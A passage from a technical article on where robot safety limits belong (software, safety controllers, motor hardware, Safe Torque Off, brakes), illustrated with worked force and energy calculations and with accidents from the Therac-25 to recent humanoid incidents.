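2. If the force still exceeds the limit, the ordinary controller moves the arm back to where it was before.
3. The safety controller allows a fixed time and then stops the arm.

Universal Robots calls the second step a "back-off" and excludes it from the safety function, because the ordinary controller carries it out. A risk assessment can rely on the torque cap and the stop but not on the back-off. If the ordinary controller has crashed, the arm may stop with a hand still trapped under it.

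The force limit also applies only at the tool and the elbow. In the example, someone whose hand is caught against the upper arm, 0.2 m from the shoulder axis, could feel 200 N from the permitted 40 Nm. The wrist joints present a similar problem because they are close to the tool, and a torque of 10 Nm produces 200 N at 5 cm. A separate function limits the clamping torque of the three wrist joints, and if a user disables it, these joints may exceed the force limit.

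### Power and force limiting under ISO 10218:2025

Safety-rated force limits matter most in applications that use power and force limiting, where people may touch the robot while it moves. The robot's design and limits must keep that contact from causing injury. Engineers distinguish clamping, in which the robot traps a body part, from transient impacts, after which the body part can move away. For impacts, Universal Robots recommends its momentum limit, which takes effect before contact because it restricts the arm's speed. With 10 kg of moving mass, for instance, a limit of 10 kg·m/s corresponds to 1 m/s.

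DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists three functions that a robot usually needs for this approach:

- a safe limit on force or torque;
- safe speed monitoring, so that the robot can still stop in time once it detects a high force;
- safe position monitoring, so that engineers can define areas according to the loads that are acceptable there.

The Franka arm has safety-rated speed and position monitoring but no safety-rated limit on force or torque. Its joint torque sensors make its reflexes sensitive, but they are not safety-rated, so they cannot provide such a limit. Franka Robotics tells people to keep out of the arm's workspace during operation. A laboratory that wants people within reach of the arm while a policy controls it needs another basis for its risk assessment, such as a very low safety-rated speed limit.

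ISO 10218 contains the main requirements for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, workpieces and surroundings. The third edition of Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, appeared in February 2025. The 2025 edition of Part 2 incorporates guidance on contact with people from ISO/TS 15066, a separate 2016 document whose annex contains thresholds from research on how much force and pressure the body tolerates. Under the new edition, only an application can qualify as collaborative, not a robot by itself.

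Manufacturers' documents still refer to the older edition. Universal Robots states that its arms meet the power and force limiting requirements in a clause of the 2011 standard. Texas Instruments' 2022 description of the general requirement, PL d with Category 3, also predates the revision. An engineer who has to comply with the 2025 edition therefore needs to check which edition an arm's certificate covers.

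The certificate also leaves the choice of limits to the integrator, the person or company that sets up the arm for its application. Universal Robots requires the settings to follow a risk assessment of each application. If the assessment sets a limit of 100 N and the integrator enters 200 N, the arm will reliably enforce 200 N. A force limit also doesn't account for the tool's shape. A force of 100 N produces a pressure of 25 N/cm² on a flat surface of 4 cm², but 500 N/cm² on an edge of 0.2 cm².

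The gripper falls largely outside these protections. Universal Robots' safety system does not protect or monitor anything the user attaches to the arm. A safeguard stop does not affect the tool's electrical connections, so a gripper can keep closing on a finger after the arm has stopped. An emergency stop cuts the tool's power, and a gripper that needs power to hold an object may then drop it. Franka Robotics says its own gripper is not part of the certified robot, and the function that cuts the gripper's power is the one with the lower PL b rating. Policies often command the gripper along with the arm, so the grip force needs its own limit in the gripper's drive or mechanics.

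## Limits set by the hardware

A program can raise a torque setting or clear a reflex, but it can't make a motor stronger than its windings, power supply and gears allow. Hardware limits therefore keep working even when every layer of software has failed. They are also crude, because a motor that can lift a 2 kg load can press on a hand just as hard, and an engineer can change that only by rebuilding the robot.

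### What the motor and its supply allow

A motor's torque is proportional to its current, so anything that caps the current caps the torque. The supply voltage and the resistance of the windings together limit the current, so a blocked Dynamixel servo never reaches its 3.2 A setting at 12 V. In motors with very low resistance, such as AthenaZero's, the drive's electronics reach their limit first.

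Heat also limits torque, but slowly. The heat produced in the windings grows with the square of the torque. *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (Gealy, McKinley and colleagues, 2019) works out the consequences for Blue, a seven-joint arm designed to sell for less than $5,000. With a fan running, its shoulder motors can produce about 20 Nm continuously, enough to hold 0.5 kg at full reach. They can hold 2 kg there for about two minutes, but then need about seven minutes to cool. An impact is over long before the motors get hot, so this limit doesn't soften it. Motors may also burn out without software protection. TriFinger clips its motor current for this reason, and AthenaZero has software safeguards that trigger at 80 °C.

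Speed has a ceiling because a turning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. Once the two voltages are nearly equal, the supply can't push enough current through the motor to speed it up further. Blue has a 48 V supply, motors that turn at 6.8 revolutions per minute for each volt, and a gear ratio of 7.125:1, so without a load

motor speed = 6.8 × 48 = 326 rpm

joint speed = 326/7.125 = 46 rpm, or 4.8 rad/s

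If one joint turns at that speed with the arm stretched out to 0.7 m, the hand moves at 3.4 m/s. Gealy and colleagues list a peak speed of 2.1 m/s.

The hardware's speed limit applies only to motion that the motor drives, since gravity or a push can turn a joint faster. The limit is also often too high to protect people. AthenaZero, for example, has thrown a tennis ball at 30.8 m/s.

### From torque to force

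When a joint presses a link against something and nothing moves, the torques around the joint balance. A contact force F at a distance r from the axis, at right angles to the link, exerts a torque of F × r. The joint can therefore push with at most

F = τ/r

This gives the Franka arm's 109 N (87 Nm at 0.8 m), if we ignore gravity.

With more than one joint, r also depends on the pose. Grimminger, Meduri and colleagues (2019), in *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research*, built a small four-legged robot called Solo, whose knee motors produce up to 2.7 Nm. When a leg pushes along the line from hip to foot, r is the distance from the knee to that line. As the leg straightens, r shrinks and the same torque produces more force. If both segments of the leg are 0.16 m long, the figures are:

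| Knee angle | Distance r | Highest force along the leg |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.113 m | 24 N |
| 150° | 0.041 m | 65 N |
| 170° | 0.014 m | 194 N |

An arm with a nearly straight elbow has a large mechanical advantage when it pushes outwards. Universal Robots' force limit allows for this by recalculating the permitted torque as the arm moves. A small motor has no such correction, so an engineer who relies on motor size to limit force has to calculate the force for the worst pose the robot can reach.

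### Why gears make an arm feel heavy

A gear with a ratio of N:1 multiplies the motor's torque by N and divides its speed by N. Its effect on inertia is larger. Suppose someone pushes a joint so that it accelerates at α, and the motor's spinning part, the rotor, has inertia J:

1. The gear makes the rotor accelerate N times as fast as the joint, at Nα.
2. Accelerating the rotor takes a torque of J × Nα at the motor.
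3. The gear multiplies that torque by N, so the person has to supply N²Jα at the joint.

The joint therefore behaves as if it had an extra inertia of N²J. For the same motor, a 100:1 gear adds (100/9)² ≈ 123 times as much inertia as a 9:1 gear.

*DexWrist* (2025) describes a robot wrist with a 13:1 gear, which multiplies the rotor's inertia of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ kg·m² by 13², to 0.00125 kg·m². A 5 kg load held 7 cm from the axis has an inertia of 0.0245 kg·m², so the motor adds about 5%. With a 100:1 gear, the same motor would add 0.074 kg·m², about three times the inertia of the load.

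The table compares two gears on Solo's motor, which produces 0.025 Nm per ampere. It assumes a 24 V supply, a current of 12 A and no friction.

| | 9:1 gear | 100:1 gear |
|---|---|---|
| Torque at the joint | 2.7 Nm | 30 Nm |
| Force 0.16 m from the axis | 17 N | 188 N |
| Unloaded speed | 84 rad/s | 7.5 rad/s |
| Reflected inertia | 81 J | 10,000 J |

A high ratio lowers the speed ceiling but raises both the force and the inertia.

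Comparing gears on the same motor exaggerates the difference between real arms, because a designer who chooses a high ratio can use a smaller motor with a lighter rotor. Morgan and colleagues point out that the two effects cancel out in an idealised calculation for motors of equal mass. Real gears add inertia and friction, so low ratios still have an advantage. In Morgan and colleagues' models, reflected inertia more than doubles the effective mass of the Franka arm, the UR5e and a comparable KUKA arm, but barely changes AthenaZero's.

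### What a torque cap leaves open

An arm with effective mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². For an effective mass of 3 kg, slightly less than the 3.3 kg Morgan and colleagues measured at the Franka arm's wrist, this energy is 1.5 J at 1 m/s and 6 J at 2 m/s.

A low torque limit doesn't prevent a 3 kg arm from reaching 6 J of kinetic energy. If a weak motor pushes the arm with a steady 10 N, the arm gains 10 J for every metre it travels unobstructed, so after 0.6 m it has 6 J and is moving at 2 m/s.

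The force of the impact depends on how short a distance the arm stops in. If the arm hits a hand resting on a table and stops within 5 mm, the average force is 6 J / 0.005 m = 1,200 N, or 120 times the motor's push. With padding that stretches the stop to 20 mm, the average is 300 N, and halving the speed to 1 m/s reduces it to 75 N. Speed therefore needs its own limit. The supply voltage seldom sets a low enough one, so it usually has to come from the controller, the drive or a safety-rated function.

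A lighter arm also carries less energy at the same speed. At 2 m/s, AthenaZero's effective mass of 0.83 kg carries 1.7 J. In Morgan and colleagues' pendulum test, the impact pushed AthenaZero's wrist back 115 mm and the pendulum kept moving forward. The Franka's wrist moved only 14 mm, and the pendulum bounced back. The effective masses differed by a factor of four, but the peak forces differed by a factor of only 1.7, partly because the 1 kg pendulum was also free to move. A hand trapped against a table can't move away, so the arm's mass would have a greater effect on the peak force.

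### Actuators with low gear ratios

Each of Solo's joints is a 150 g module with a brushless motor, a two-stage toothed-belt reduction of 9:1, and an angle sensor on the motor shaft, all in a 3D-printed shell. The module has no torque sensor. Belt friction is low enough that the drive can control torque through current alone, with 0.225 Nm of joint torque per ampere.

Grimminger and colleagues dropped a leg from 0.24 m ten times, with the motors imitating a soft spring. The impact caused large, oscillating forces for the first 50 ms, after which the leg behaved like a spring. The leg also jumped 0.65 m and landed without damage.

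The TriFinger robot uses three of these joints in each finger. Impacts don't break the transmission because it passes the force on to the motor, which turns. With high-ratio gears, the impact would have to accelerate a large reflected inertia through the gear teeth. Wüthrich and colleagues added soft fingertips to dampen impacts. In their durability tests, one finger made fast movements in free space for 79 days before a belt broke, and in another test a shell broke after 72 days. Two robots of a closely related version made random movements for a week, including collisions between fingers, and nothing broke. These few tests show that the hardware can withstand rough use by an untrained policy, but they provide little evidence about injuries to people.

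A backdrivable joint also takes time to detect contact. Grimminger and colleagues detected contact from motor current, but to avoid false alarms they had to set the threshold so high that detection took about 31 ms. A switch in the foot took about 3 ms. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 31 mm in 31 ms.

*MIDAS Hand* (2026) measured backdrivability directly by locking all the joints of a robot hand except one, pushing on that joint with a force gauge and recording the torque at which it started to move. Each motor-driven joint of the MIDAS Hand needed 0.02 Nm. The joints of another hand, the Sharpa Wave, needed between 0.03 and 0.62 Nm, and those of a third, the Wuji, could not be moved. At 5 cm from the axis, 0.02 Nm is a push of 0.4 N and 0.62 Nm is a push of 12 N.

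AthenaZero applies the same principle to a full-size arm. It is quasi-direct-drive, meaning that large motors drive the joints through very low gear ratios, 5:1 in the shoulder. Belts allow one of the elbow motors to sit closer to the shoulder, and the finger motors are in the torso. As a result, the parts beyond the shoulder weigh 6.0 kg, compared with 11.1 kg on the Franka arm. Even the upper arm has an effective mass similar to that of a conventional arm's wrist, which matters because a person can collide with any part of a robot.

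AthenaZero has low inertia, but its shoulder's 90 Nm of torque could still press with about 112 N at 0.8 m, slightly more than the Franka arm. The low inertia makes impacts milder, but protecting a person trapped between the arm and a table still requires a torque limit in software or firmware.

### The case for stiffer arms

Quasi-direct-drive arms have low inertia at the expense of payload and precision. Blue can carry 2 kg continuously with its arm partly bent, or 4 kg for 70% of the time. Gealy and colleagues sent it back to the same position 133 times, and it always came within 3.7 mm of the centre. *Force-Based Viscosity and Elasticity Measurements for Material Biomechanical Characterisation* (2025) reports that the UR3e, a small conventional arm, carries 3 kg and returns to within 0.03 mm. The test methods may differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of two orders of magnitude. AthenaZero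 missed its target positions by an average of 3 mm when unloaded and 12 mm with a 1.8 kg load, and it can't hold more than 2 kg at full reach for long.

Gealy and colleagues argue that precision matters less for a learned policy, which can use camera images to correct its errors. That is plausible for clearing a table, but less so for fitting a connector with 0.2 mm of clearance.

A payload also reduces the benefit of a light arm, because the object moves with the hand. A 1.8 kg load would raise AthenaZero's effective mass at the wrist from 0.83 kg to roughly 2.6 kg, and the Franka arm's from 3.3 kg to 5.1 kg. The Franka's effective mass would then be about twice AthenaZero's, down from four times.

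The alternative is a stiff, strong arm that relies on safety-rated control. Morgan and colleagues object that such arms depend on programmed safeguards for their safety and must run far below their top speed where contact is likely. Newer arms are designed to slow down only when something is near. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm had been certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm carries 5 kg at up to 10 m/s without a fence, and adjusts its speed when built-in sensors detect nearby objects.

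These figures come from the manufacturer's press release. A 5 kg payload moving at 10 m/s has 250 J of kinetic energy, before counting the arm itself. If detection fails, nothing in the hardware makes that impact survivable. The safety of such an arm depends on the low failure rate required for its PL d rating and on whether the sensors can detect everything that matters. Heavy or precise work may require this kind of arm, since a light one can't do the job. For light objects and a policy that is still learning, a low-inertia arm has the advantage of limiting the force of an impact even if nothing detects the person.

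### End stops, springs and brakes

An end stop is a solid block that a joint hits at the end of its range. If an angle sensor slips, every position limit in software shifts with it, but the end stop stays where it is. The stop has to absorb the joint's kinetic energy, which is 3.4 J for a joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m² turning at 2.62 rad/s. If the stop gives way by 2 mm, the average force on it is about 1,700 N. Software limits should therefore act first, with the end stop as a backup. Some joints have no end stop. On Solo, only the cables limit the rotation, to about three turns in each direction.

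Springs and counterweights can reduce the torque that a motor needs, and a smaller motor limits how hard the arm can push. For example, a shoulder motor might need 30 Nm to hold up the arm and another 10 Nm for the task. If a faulty command applies all 40 Nm upwards, gravity cancels 30 Nm and the arm pushes with 10 Nm. If the command applies it downwards, gravity adds to the motor's torque and the arm pushes with 70 Nm, or 88 N at 0.8 m from the shoulder. If a spring carries the arm's weight, a 10 Nm motor is enough, and the arm can push with no more than 12.5 N at that distance in either direction. The two-armed PR2 has a mechanism of this kind, which let its designers use smaller motors. A balanced arm also stays up when the power fails, although a payload can still pull it down.

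A spring between the motor and the joint softens impacts by letting the link give way before the rotor has to accelerate. However, it also makes the arm slower to respond to commands and harder to control.

A holding brake locks a joint. Usually, a spring presses the brake shut and an electromagnet holds it open, so the brake closes when the power fails. The arm can fall until the brake grips. If that takes 50 ms, the end of a uniform horizontal link with negligible friction drops about 18 mm. Some gears hold a load without a brake. The joints in *Daily Assistive Modular Robot Design Based on Multi-Objective Black-Box Optimization* (2023) include a 50:1 worm gear, which the motor can turn but the load can't. Since a locked joint can trap a person, either kind of lock needs a release. The worm-gear joint has one that lets a person move the robot by hand.

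### How Safe Torque Off works

The drive of a brushless motor feeds each winding through a pair of transistors. The high-side transistor connects the winding to the positive side of the supply, and the low-side transistor connects it to the negative side. Current has to enter the motor through a high-side transistor and leave through a low-side one. To keep the motor turning, the drive has to keep changing which transistors are on.

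Safe Torque Off (STO) blocks this switching with two separate channels. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* describes a drive in which one channel disconnects the high-side transistors and the other disconnects the low-side ones. Both inputs need about 24 V before the motor can run. If either input loses voltage, for instance because someone presses an emergency stop or a wire breaks, current has no complete path and the motor can't produce torque. If one channel fails to switch off, the other still prevents torque.

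If the wires of the two STO channels touch, the voltage on one can keep the other switched on. Aerotech's drive doesn't check for this, so the external safety device has to detect the short circuit, or the wiring has to prevent it. Aerotech also tells users to test each channel separately, from once a year to once a day depending on the safety rating they need. A plug-in circuit board bypasses STO, so anyone who leaves it in place is working without STO's protection.

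Drives also differ in how fast STO acts. Kollmorgen's *STO (Safe Torque Off)* lists a delay of less than 10 ms, after which the motor coasts. Aerotech builds in a delay of 450 to 550 ms so the software can slow the motor first. Aerotech says a safety assessment must not count on this controlled stop, because the software isn't safety-rated. An arm that keeps moving at 1 m/s through the whole delay travels up to 0.55 m, and a faulty command could speed it up during that time.

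Safe torque off (STO) stops the motor from driving a dangerous motion, but it also removes the torque that holds up a load. Kollmorgen warns that a vertical load could fall and tells users to add a mechanical block, such as a holding brake. Backdrivable arms are especially prone to falling because they have little friction. Turning one of the Blue arm's belt drives from outside takes only 0.89 Nm, while a 1 kg object held 0.5 m from the axis exerts 4.9 Nm. A 2 kg payload that falls 0.5 m gains 9.8 J, more than the 6 J of a 3 kg arm moving at 2 m/s. On an arm without brakes or springs, switching off the torque can therefore cause a harder impact than the motion it was meant to stop.

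### Robots that fall when the power fails

On a robot that balances, the motors hold up the whole machine. Solo weighs 2.2 kg and stands 0.24 m high at the hip, so it can release only about 5 J if it collapses. Neura Robotics' two-legged 4NE1 weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), according to a Mint report from a Chicago trade show. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 630 J. If a robot 1.8 m tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, and the robot can strike anyone within 1.8 m.

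Neura's founder, David Reger, told the reporter that if a joint such as the knee stops responding, the 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. He was describing the design, not reporting a test. Collapsing this way keeps most of the fall's energy within a smaller area but doesn't reduce the total. Recovering balance requires a working battery, computer and motors. After a total loss of power, the robot's posture and the friction in its joints determine whether it folds or topples.

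The robot could also kneel before the power goes off, much as an arm slows to a standstill in a category 1 stop. That works for a planned stop, but the robot needs its balance software to kneel safely. Unless that software is safety-rated, a safety assessment can't rely on it, for the same reason that Aerotech excludes its controlled stop.

Some makers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot will not fall.

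In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, David Brandt is sceptical that humanoids suit industrial work. He is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, whose arms compete with humanoids for that work. Brandt points out that a power failure, a defect or a software error can make a balancing robot fall, and that a falling robot is a physical hazard if it weighs more than 30 kg. He adds that safety functions may have to reach PL e, the highest performance level, in some settings. That would require redundant, fault-tolerant systems built from certified components.

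Brandt also argues that a robot's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. If each joint has a 99.9% chance of working over some period and the robot needs all of them, a robot with 27 joints has a 97% chance of working, and one with 200 has an 82% chance. Brandt says a typical humanoid has about 200 degrees of freedom, which seems high, since AthenaZero has 27 joints in its torso, arms and hands. The argument also assumes that a single failure disables the robot, but a humanoid can stay upright with a broken finger. His point about falls doesn't depend on either figure.

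He describes the rules for balancing robots as fragmented. An independent review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), supports this with its finding that safety standards lag behind the technology.

ISO 25785-1, which is in development, will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that actively control their stability, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. According to the proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, existing standards leave a gap because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial settings.

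Carole Franklin of the US-based Association for Advancing Automation told ZDNet Korea that the project gained formal approval in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. She expects publication around May 2028. ISO lists the document as a committee draft, which the committee is still reviewing. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft international standard and needs the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO (2026). A final draft must then pass a vote with the same threshold. The German standards body DIN lists the project as a planned European standard too.

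Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports on a different international standard, which tests how well legged robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. Passing such a test doesn't show what happens to bystanders when a robot loses power. ISO 25785-1 won't cover homes, although some makers plan to sell humanoids for them. For now, factories can physically separate robots from people. Agility's humanoids already work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts plant.

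## Failures in which the limit sat in the wrong layer

Few robot accidents lead to a published technical investigation. The best-documented case of a limit in the wrong layer involves a medical machine with a computer, motors, sensors and interlocks much like a robot's.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with a beam of either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven of the machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the causes from lawsuits and regulators' files.

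The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had circuits that monitored the beam independently of the computer. It also had mechanical interlocks, which block an action until some condition is met. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

One job of the software was to keep two things consistent. A turntable moved different equipment into the beam's path for X-rays and for electrons, and the beam's settings had to match. At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, they didn't:

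1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake. The software began setting the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds were over.
3. The software looked for edits only while it set the first magnet. It missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
4. A separate routine read the new entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
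5. No check compared the two, and the screen showed "beam ready".

The patient was due to receive 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. The same fault killed another patient at the centre, treated by the same operator three weeks after the first.

The machine's dose limit depended on ion chambers, sensors that measure radiation, and the concentrated beam saturated them. The display showed 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, so she pressed a key to continue. The limit was also slow, because the software shut the beam off only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s travels 30 cm in that time.

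The Therac-20 shows that hardware protection would have caught the fault that killed patients on the Therac-25, because its software contained the same bug. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped on a Therac-20 up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to unusual ways of editing the treatment data. The bug was only a nuisance on this machine because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

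Nobody looked for the bug because the Therac-20's hardware blocked its effects. The school's machine had been blowing fuses ever since it was acquired, and AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25. A limit in a low layer protects best when someone investigates each time it is triggered.

In January 1987 a different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. During setup, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was above zero. The counter occupied one byte, which could hold no number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero. The patient, who was due to receive 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL fixed the bug by storing a constant in place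 of the count. The speed limits in the WAM's Safety Module have a similar weakness, since they turn negative above 8 m/s.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation, and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. One of its directors wrote that he was not convinced the software was free of other glitches that could cause serious injury. AECL added the interlock, along with an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse. An AECL manager said the Yakima overdose would have been prevented by changes that were planned after the Tyler overdoses but not yet installed.

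Leveson and Turner attribute the accidents to more than the missing interlocks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. AECL also told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. For three of the six accidents, nobody can determine which software error was responsible. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. The evidence for the misplaced limit is still unusually strong, because two machines had the same bug and only the one without the protective circuits hurt anyone.

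In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson (2017) found that software still often replaces hardware backups and often controls the ones that remain. Security researchers have also found that ordinary software can change the safety settings of some robots.

### The chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022, a robot arm broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at the Moscow Chess Open. According to The Washington Times (2022), video shows the arm removing a piece and the boy quickly moving another onto the same square. The arm then closed on his finger instead of the piece. It took about 15 seconds to free him.

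The published explanations come from chess officials. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that the federation had rented the robot and that its operators had apparently overlooked some flaws (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). He also said that the boy should have given the robot time to respond. The federation's vice-president, Sergei Smagin, told a Russian news agency that the boy had probably broken safety rules (The Moscow Times, 2022).

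No technical account of the cause appears to be public, so it is unknown whether the arm lacked a force limit, had one that was too high for a child's finger, or had one that failed. The officials' account does show that the operators relied on players to keep their hands away during the robot's turn, which is an unreliable safeguard when a seven-year-old is playing against a clock.

### The Unitree H1 on its stand

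Two videos from 2025 show a Unitree H1, a 47 kg humanoid, flailing while it hangs from a stand. The cause of the first event, in May, is unknown, so it can't be used as evidence about which layer should enforce limits. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reports a YouTube channel's theory that a tether at the robot's head made its balance software react as if it were falling. heise's *Malfunction* suggests an error in the code. Unitree had confirmed neither explanation.

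In the video of the July event, the robot thrashes until the whole stand crashes to the ground, narrowly missing the technicians. The robot was run by REK, a company that stages fights between humanoids. REK's Cix Liv said the team had run a "full body policy" while the robot's feet weren't touching the ground (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). Nobody has independently verified the clip, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

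Liv's explanation is technically plausible. A policy trained to balance a standing robot corrects a tilt by pushing against the floor. When the robot hangs in the air, the push doesn't correct the tilt, so the policy may respond with a larger movement, which doesn't work either. Every part of the software could be working as its developers intended, which would fit Leveson's observation that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

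If Liv is right, the missing limit was a requirement that the feet carry the robot's weight when the policy runs. A motor drive can't check this, because it measures only its own motor. The real-time controller can, if it estimates the load on each foot as Muraccioli and colleagues' filter does. It could block a walking policy from starting until the estimated load is close to the robot's weight, about 460 N. It could also stop the policy if both feet stay unloaded for more than half a second. A jump 0.2 m high keeps the feet off the ground for 0.4 seconds, so small jumps would still be possible.

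Torque limits in the drives could have weakened the thrashing. New Atlas gives the H1's maximum joint torque as 360 Nm, which produces 450 N at a point 0.8 m from the joint. The drives have to permit large torques for the robot's more athletic movements, but the robot doesn't need them during a test on a stand, so an engineer could set a much lower cap until it is on the ground.

Hanging from a stand is also a normal way to start H1. The *H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a distributor, describes how the robot hangs from a gantry and an operator steadies it by a rope while it stands up. The manual also warns users to confirm that the robot is in developer mode before they start their own software, because commands may otherwise conflict. Users confirm the mode with a button combination on the remote control. A program could make this check every time, without relying on a person to remember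 it.

### The humanoid at the restaurant

In early 2026, a dancing humanoid knocked plates and chopsticks off a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. An employee said someone had accidentally switched it to a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot*). But Haidilao told NBC News that the robot was following a pre-programmed routine and had come closer to the table than usual at a guest's request (summarised in Particle.news, *Haidilao Says Viral Restaurant Robot Was Following Pre‑Programmed Routine After Plate‑Smashing Video*).

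Both accounts could be true. Neither describes a fault in the controller or the motors, and no engineer's report has settled the matter. On either account, only the staff's judgement kept the dance away from the diners. A drive can't measure the distance to a table, so software with access to cameras or other range sensors would have to enforce a limit on distance. It could block a vigorous dance from starting unless there was enough free space around the robot.

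Three servers ended up holding the robot by a strap on its neck. According to The American Bazaar, the robot may have had a kill switch that the staff didn't know how to use. Leveson recommends making it easy to put a machine into a safe state and hard to put it into a dangerous one. If the employee's account is correct, the restaurant had the opposite arrangement, because one accidental input started the vigorous dance and containing the robot took three people.

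### Performances in China

China News Weekly's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) describes three accidents in which humanoids hurt spectators. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) describes another, in Shaanxi.

| Date and place | What happened | Barrier | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, science museum in Xiangyang | Robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face; she lost four teeth and needed three stitches | None | Operator misjudged the distance and made an operating error, according to the museum |
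| February 2026, shopping plaza in Chengdu | Robot left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised | None | None |
| March 2026, public show in Shaanxi | Robot's arm struck a boy in the face | Cordon | None |
| June 2026, amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang | Robot kicked a boy in the abdomen | None | None |

The Urumqi kick became widely known through a video of the robot in a blue clown wig. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and notes that the cause was not established. The cause could have been a mistimed command, a routine that carried the robot too far, or the boy stepping forward, and each would call for a different limit.

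The Xiangyang accident is the only one that someone responsible has explained. If the museum is right, the limit on distance depended entirely on the operator's judgment. A museum official had said that the operator was still in training, and the girl's family asked several times for training records but received none. The manager of an amusement park told the magazine that anyone can learn to run such a robot with a remote control, and that the industry has no common safety standard. His park bans large, fast movements near children, but he admits that such rules depend on self-discipline.

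An operator can't use the emergency stop on the remote control to stop a kick that has already begun. If the foot moves at 5 m/s, it covers the last 0.7 m in 0.14 seconds, which is shorter than a person's reaction time. The emergency stop can prevent the next kick, but to prevent the first injury, the limit has to act before the movement starts, either by keeping people away or by keeping the robot from kicking when someone is close.

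A barrier needs no software and still works if the robot's computer fails, but it has to be far enough from the robot's planned path. If the robot can reach 0.7 m with its leg and may walk off its path at 1 m/s for 1.5 seconds before the operator stops it, the barrier has to stand at least 2.2 m from that path. In Shaanxi, either the cordon was within the robot's reach or the boy had crossed it.

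Moving a limit into hardware doesn't help if the hardware measures the wrong thing. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a 1981 accident at a Japanese plant where unhooking a gate in the safety fence cut the power to a robot. The maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over the fence instead, and the robot crushed him. The interlock was in hardware, independent of the robot's program, and nothing suggests that it was faulty, but it detected an open gate rather than a person. A sensor monitoring the area inside the fence, such as a laser scanner, could have detected him.

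Chip makers are trying to give humanoids this kind of detection. According to Mint, Nvidia has announced a system that interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot when conditions aren't safe. Nvidia's Amit Goel said its software lets the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" run together and exchange information often. An engineer would need to find out which processors, sensors and power supplies the two share before counting them as independent.

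### Damage to the robots

The H1 also damaged itself, and Liv asked viewers to share the July video so he could pay for the repairs. By his account, the damage came from a policy running in a situation it wasn't meant for, and the foot-load check would have protected the robot as well as the technicians.

Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's new H2-X humanoid lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou in October 2026. Unitree had not commented, so it is unclear whether a limit was missing, but torque limits give a leg little protection in a hard landing. Unitree says the robot can jump from a platform about 4 m high. It would land at 8.9 m/s, and if its legs bend by 0.3 m while it stops, they have to support an average of 14 times its weight. Lowering the torque limit doesn't reduce the energy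 of the fall. It makes the legs fold sooner, and the body may then hit the ground, so protecting the leg requires a limit on which jumps the policy may attempt.

Limits on single commands do little to prevent failures from wear. In TriFinger's durability tests, a belt broke even though it had only been moving a finger in free space. Replacing parts after a set number of hours would prevent such failures better than lowering the torque limit.

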